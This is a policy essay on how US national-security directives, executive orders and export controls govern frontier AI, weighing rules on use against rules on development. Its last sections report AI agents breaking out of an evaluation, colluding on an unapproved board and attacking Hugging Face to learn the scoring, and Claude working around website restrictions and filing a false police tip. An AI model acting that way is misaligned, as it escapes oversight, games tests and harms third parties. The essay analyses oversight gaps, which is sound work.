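Commerce's proposed rule counted this kind of adaptation as training, but the runs are far too small to trigger its reporting requirement. The cluster in the example could adapt the small model in under a second. The small model could pick out the wrong building for an air strike, yet it also falls outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires at least tens of billions of parameters.

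The computing power used to train a model does not show what the model will be used for. Software that recognises tanks may take the same amount to train as software that recognises tractors. If the Army adapted a large model for targeting, the company that trained it would have reported the original training run, but the report would not have covered the targeting.

Lowering the computing threshold for targeting models, as the order did for biology, would not work well. The government can identify a model trained mainly on DNA sequences by its data, but the same satellite images can train a model for air strikes or for crop surveys. The government would have to ask what the model was for, which would make the threshold close to a rule about use.

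A computing-power threshold is better suited to a different danger, a general model with abilities that nobody has yet decided how to use. A developer can calculate the total number of training operations in advance, so officials can learn of the model before anyone has it. The threshold goes out of date as better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations, and the Commerce Department was supposed to keep updating it.

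California's SB 53 still uses a computing threshold of 10^26 training operations, but the federal government has moved to measuring models' abilities directly. Under the June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews, classified tests of a model's hacking skills determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

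### Reasons for governing use

Neither memorandum explains directly why it concentrates on use. Officials have stated some of the likely reasons, while others are inferences.

Officials say that private companies lead the technology. NSM-25 describes a shift in AI "mostly outside of Government", with the computing power and expertise concentrated in the private sector. Nguyen infers that agencies, which can't replicate this technology, have to manage it through contracts and testing. That explains why a memorandum addressed to agencies contains little about training. It doesn't show that training is beyond the government's reach, because officials obtained information from the same companies under the 2023 order.

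Officials have also said that harm depends on the mission. The Framework warned that risks can arise when an agency uses AI in a context "for which it was not intended". A model that miscounts one vehicle in twenty may be accurate enough for a traffic survey, but if an artillery unit relies on the count when it fires, the error may kill someone. This is the best argument for rules on use, since no developer can test a general model for every job a customer might give it.

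The law of armed conflict may also help explain why the rules govern use. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These judgments can be made only about a particular attack, not about a training run. Even when lawyers review a weapon before anyone uses it, they have to consider how the armed forces intend to use it. The Framework requires any use of force "informed by AI systems" to comply with this law. It does not give that as a reason for not regulating training, so the connection is an inference.

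Both memoranda give accountability as a reason. NSM-25 called for a "responsible human chain of command", and President Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that trust in the armed forces rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". A commander chooses the time, place and target of an attack and can fairly answer for those choices, but not for a mistake a company's engineers made with the training data a year earlier, which the commander may have no way to discover.

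The last reason, that agencies resist limits on their own capability, is an inference, and officials would probably phrase it differently. In NSPM-11, President Trump complained that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed AI adoption. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), which covers technology in general, calls for changing or eliminating "excessive regulation". NSM-25 warned that the country could lose ground to competitors if it did not act with "responsible speed". An agency trying to build large computing facilities has an obvious reason to oppose a limit on computing power.

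That resistance doesn't explain why the rules favour use over development. President Trump's complaint about bureaucracy was partly about the 2024 rules on use, which he rescinded. Agencies that dislike limits will probably oppose them on both use and development.

### Objections to relying on use rules

A model can do harm before any agency officially uses it. Suppose a government laboratory trains a model to break into computers, purely as research. A foreign intelligence service might steal it mid-project, or the model might escape a badly isolated test network and attack a hospital. The Framework's safeguards would not have applied to the research. The 2023 order addressed this kind of danger in private companies by requiring them to report test results on a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

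The danger can also be physical. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which sets up an Energy Department AI programme, calls for a review of robotic laboratories that could carry out "AI-directed experimentation and manufacturing". NSPM-11 directs the department to use the same programme to develop AI for national security missions. If an AI system chooses which chemicals a robot mixes, a mistake during a trial can injure someone in the room.

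Defenders of use rules can fairly point out that other rules cover laboratories, including those on network security, classified information and workplace safety. The Trump administration also accepts that models need protection before deployment. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that NSPM-11 directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. But protecting a model from theft doesn't check whether the model itself is dangerous, and a well-guarded laboratory can still train a model that deceives its testers.

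Rules on use also become less efficient when one model serves many missions, an arrangement both administrations wanted. NSM-25 predicted that a "shared, multi-purpose AI capability" could replace many specialised tools, and NSPM-11 also calls for agencies to share models. If each office reviews only its own use, there may be nobody responsible for a fault in the shared model.

If 20 offices use the same model, and it makes a particular dangerous error once in every 10,000 requests, an office that tests it with 500 requests has about a 5% chance of seeing the error. If all 20 run that test, there is a 63% chance that at least one will see it, but the others will learn of it only if an office that saw it tells them. NSM-25 called for policies on sharing such information between the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks. The public text of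 NSPM-11 sets up exchanges for data and models but has no similar provision for faults.

The offices have different data, and a mistake would have different consequences in each, so the 20 reviews would still be necessary after one thorough test of the shared model. But the test would let the reviews focus on those differences, and the agencies could fix a common fault once.

The gap would be widest if the government trained its own frontier model, which NSPM-11 allows in some cases. The planned computing facilities might make this easier, although the memorandum does not specify whether they are for training models or only for running them. Nguyen believes the government can't replicate the companies' technology, which suggests that it won't train such a model soon.

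Few of the existing rules were written with government agencies developing their own AI in mind. The 2023 reporting requirement is no longer in force, New York's RAISE Act does not count agencies as developers, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. Congress ordered the Pentagon to produce an assessment method, but that method would not bind an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon.

NSM-25 contained one rule for models that agencies trained themselves. If an agency developed a dual-use foundation model largely from biological or chemical data and released it to the public, the agency had to follow federal safety guidance "as appropriate and feasible". The rule didn't cover secret models, even if they were more dangerous. NSM-25 also directed the Energy Department to prepare to test models, including the government's own, for nuclear risks, but it didn't require agencies to submit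 their models. Both provisions ended in June 2026.

NSPM-11's general policies would still apply to a government-trained model, and the overdue governance policy could add rules for training. Until it does, no public rule specifies when an agency must pause a training run, which dangerous abilities it must test for during the run, or whom it must warn if it finds one. Congress would probably learn of a large project through the budget, because it would have to fund the computing facilities, but an agency can request money for computers without disclosing what it plans to train on them.

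## Do the rules address the risks of the most capable models?

The national-security rules address only some of these risks. They deal mainly with models that an agency has already decided to use. A very capable model can also do harm during a company's own tests, or after criminals or foreign spies get hold of it, and the federal government relies mainly on companies' cooperation to address those risks. In June 2026, it also used an export-control law to make one company stop foreigners from using two models.

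### Five risks

- A model can act outside its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- A model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Suppose a small group is trying to grow a dangerous virus and keeps failing. A model that could explain each failure might replace the expert the group was unable to recruit.
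- A model can make a large cyberattack possible. If a gang used one to find a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals share, it could close them all on the same day.
- Someone can steal a model or copy its abilities. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities from its models by questioning them systematically, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*
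- Officials can use AI against the public. An intelligence chief could have software list everyone who attended a protest and search their records for something embarrassing.

Official misuse is the only one of the five risks that depends on the government using the model. It is also the risk the 2024 Framework covered in most detail.

### Who tested frontier models under NSM-25

NSM-25 divided the testing of frontier models between a civilian institute and the national security agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, was the government's main contact for developers and led the unclassified tests. These tests were meant to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the creation of other models with the same abilities.

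The classified tests went to agencies with the relevant secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how far a model could accelerate offensive cyber operations. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, had the same time to work on tests for nuclear and radiological risks. It was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. Where appropriate, it would also test a version given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, which was sensible because a thief could give a stolen model the same training.

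Classified testing for biological and chemical risks was further behind. Agencies had 210 days just to write a roadmap, which had to include ways to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

Companies could decline any of these tests. If the institute concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, it was to tell the developer and recommend precautions, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay a release. The White House let each agency that wanted to use a model judge whether it suited the government's own national security work, and the institute had no part in that decision. The institute had to report its findings to the president every year, but NSM-25 did not require a public version.

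All of these testing deadlines fell after President Biden left office. The Trump administration kept the institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy away from "AI safety", such as aligning models with human values, and towards "AI security", such as protecting models from cyberattacks.

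CAISI still tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with the two companies did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

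When President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, he ended the presidential instructions for all this work, though agencies can continue it under their other powers. The public text of NSPM-11 is not addressed to the Secretary of Commerce and does not mention CAISI or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The classified annex may cover these weapons.

The nuclear tests would be the hardest for companies to replace. A developer can hire biologists and hackers, but if its staff aren't allowed to know a weapons secret, they can't easily check whether a model has pieced it together.

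### Testing and security under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 ordered standard testing methods for national security uses. They must cover how to check that a high-security system meets its requirements and continues to meet them. The methods could reduce duplicate testing of the same model by many offices, but the memorandum does not require anyone to test a model before its public release.

The provisions on theft are more practical than those in NSM-25. The earlier memorandum warned that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI, and told intelligence officials to list the most likely ways that foreign actors could compromise its supply chain. NSPM-11 orders partnerships through which agencies may:

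- share intelligence about threats
- help companies vet their staff
- join companies in exercises that probe for weaknesses
- improve the physical and digital security of data centres
- support security research that companies can't do alone.

This help could matter a lot, because a company may not know that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its engineers. But the White House limited the partnerships to "willing" companies, so under NSPM-11 the agencies cannot insist if a developer turns down an offer to vet its staff. The memorandum's baseline security practices apply to the national security agencies themselves.

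Export rules leave another gap. A Biden-era regulation would have added model weights to the list of controlled exports, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. The regulation would not have deterred spies, but it could have discouraged a company from storing its weights in a poorly guarded data centre abroad.

As with most of the memorandum's other tasks, it is unclear whether officials finished the testing methods or the security practices on time.

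### The executive order on early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had advanced hacking abilities. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the voluntary process has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
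2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. A company that runs power stations could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before criminals could use the same model. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

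The NSA is a reasonable choice to judge a model's hacking ability, because it knows which attacks would be new. But it also spies on foreign computer networks. If a model reveals a flaw in widely used software, the agency could help repair the flaw, or keep it secret and exploit it. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure but doesn't specify them.

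The order's most important limit is that only cyber capabilities count towards designation. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a pathogen would not be covered. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, or that the review may be too short to find the danger. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would give attackers a new target.

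The government reportedly finished the framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. On 1 September, Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four federal offices for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies taking part (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check how many models the NSA has designated or whether any company has refused a review.

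### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security explained on 8 June that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and predicted that the courts would quickly block one created without it.

Four days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

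The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders can't tell who was right without the government's evidence. Anthropic also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. If so, cooperating with voluntary testing did not protect the company from a sudden shutdown.

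The legal basis was shaky. Commerce sent its letter under a procedure that lets it tell a company confidentially that a particular export now needs a licence. The regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals in general. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, because the user receives text, not the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

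Commerce's best reply would be that someone who asks the model enough questions can copy its abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing this to ordinary software. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude that version. This is a good argument about customers, but it is weaker for foreign employees who handle the weights themselves.

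A company sued over the order on 23 June. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet those commitments or if circumstances changed.

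### Is this licensing?

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, because the government had requested this, though not ordered it. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

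Adam Conner, who wrote that article, followed it in October with *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) in Lawfare, which points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers because they don't have the text. His main argument, set out in the earlier article, is that no single step created a licensing system, but the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. A company that has watched officials force a rival's product off the market has good reason to treat a government request as an order.

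This complaint extends beyond the president's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded in June that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous.

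Conner is right about the pressure on companies, but a licensing law would normally require every developer to apply, and it would give applicants published standards and a way to appeal. The executive order doesn't require anyone to apply, so the current arrangement can be harsh on companies that officials notice, while a developer that avoids attention could still release a dangerous model without a review. The public evidence comes mostly from two companies in a few weeks of one summer, which is too little to show how the framework has worked since August.

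The critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The James Madison Institute warns that any such power will be used for political ends, and prefers that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. That warning is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against legislation after June, when the government blocked two models without any new law.

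### Power over companies and limits on agencies

The tests, early access and export controls all concern what a company may release and to whom. They do not limit what the government does with the same model.

Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into the computers that control a power grid. Under the June order, the government could examine the model first and help choose which utilities get it early. The order would not stop an intelligence agency from using the model against another country's grid. Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review of such an attack, because it excludes cyber capabilities. The 2024 Framework did limit agencies, but it did not cover a criminal who used the same model.

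Control over releases can also make official misuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the order describes partners only in terms of secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and if the list stayed secret, the excluded party might not find out until after the vote.

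### Where the rules reach

The table covers public federal rules as of early December 2026. State laws add some planning and reporting duties for large developers. The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI is due to report in January.

| Risk | During development | Around public release | Use by a national security agency | Where no specific rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting outside instructions | Nothing binding | Voluntary CAISI tests | NSPM-11 requires steerable and controllable systems | An agency's experiments with a model it has not adopted |
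| Help with biological or nuclear weapons | Nothing binding | Voluntary CAISI tests | Only general duties in NSPM-11's public text | Required testing for these dangers, at any stage |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Developers can ask the NSA to assess a model | Voluntary early access; export controls in some cases | General law; Directive 3000.09 does not apply | A developer that declines a review and that officials leave alone |
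| Theft of a model | Government help for willing companies | The same help | Security rules for national security systems | A developer that refuses help and has no Pentagon contract |
| Misuse by officials | NSPM-11 bars agencies from developing AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance | Nothing | The same ban, plus the Constitution and surveillance law | Intrusive uses that the agency's lawyers consider lawful |

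Large companies run their own tests, so an empty cell does not mean that a developer does no testing. General criminal law also covers several of these dangers. For example, the June order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But prosecution comes after the damage and requires a culprit within reach of an American court.

NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance, but the officials who must apply the ban are the same ones who might want the surveillance, so the rules protect against official misuse less than that row of the table suggests.

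### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

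Suppose a military cyber unit had been running the same test. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is steerable and controllable, and these agents were neither. But the unit could answer that it had not yet adopted the agents and was testing whether they met that requirement. The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, which the unit would have been doing when the attack began.

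Directive 3000.09 would not have applied to a cyber capability. The June order would not have helped either, because it concerns the release of models and this harm came from a test. The 2024 Framework was no longer in force, and it exempted basic research and the tests it required agencies to run. The exemption for tests covered only "controlled conditions", so lawyers could have argued that it ended when the agents got out, but by then Hugging Face would already have been under attack.

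The ordinary cybersecurity rules for national security systems are the ones most likely to have prevented the break-in. A military network might have contained the agents better than OpenAI's did, particularly if it had no connection to the internet. But those rules are mainly meant to keep out intruders and protect secrets, and a unit could follow them without considering that hundreds of its own agents might cooperate to escape.

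The aftermath would have differed more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The federal government is generally immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them, so a state would have found it much harder to sue the Pentagon. The military might also have classified the whole episode. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) links such breakouts to the case for independent oversight. An independent overseer of military tests would need security clearances and a right to be told promptly about accidents.

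### Claude's actions on government websites

The second incident was less dramatic but closer to everyday use. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

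In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune. The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

If a military intelligence office had adopted Claude as a research assistant and the same thing had happened, NSPM-11 would have applied more clearly than in the Hugging Face case. The office would have had to be able to monitor and correct the assistant's work. But the memorandum sets no time limit for noticing a mistake, so the office could have claimed to comply even if it took two months to find the tip.

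On an ordinary Pentagon system, the civilian rules in M-25-21 would also have applied, but their main safeguards are for high-impact uses, and using a general research assistant probably isn't one. An office could reasonably have classed the tool as low-risk, and it could still have sent police a false lead in a murder case. Police might have taken a tip that appeared to come from a military office more seriously than one that looked like spam, and they might have questioned an innocent person.

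A commander could have cut off the assistant's internet access as quickly as Anthropic did. Neither NSPM-11's public text nor M-25-21 would clearly have required the office to tell the police that its software had sent the tip.
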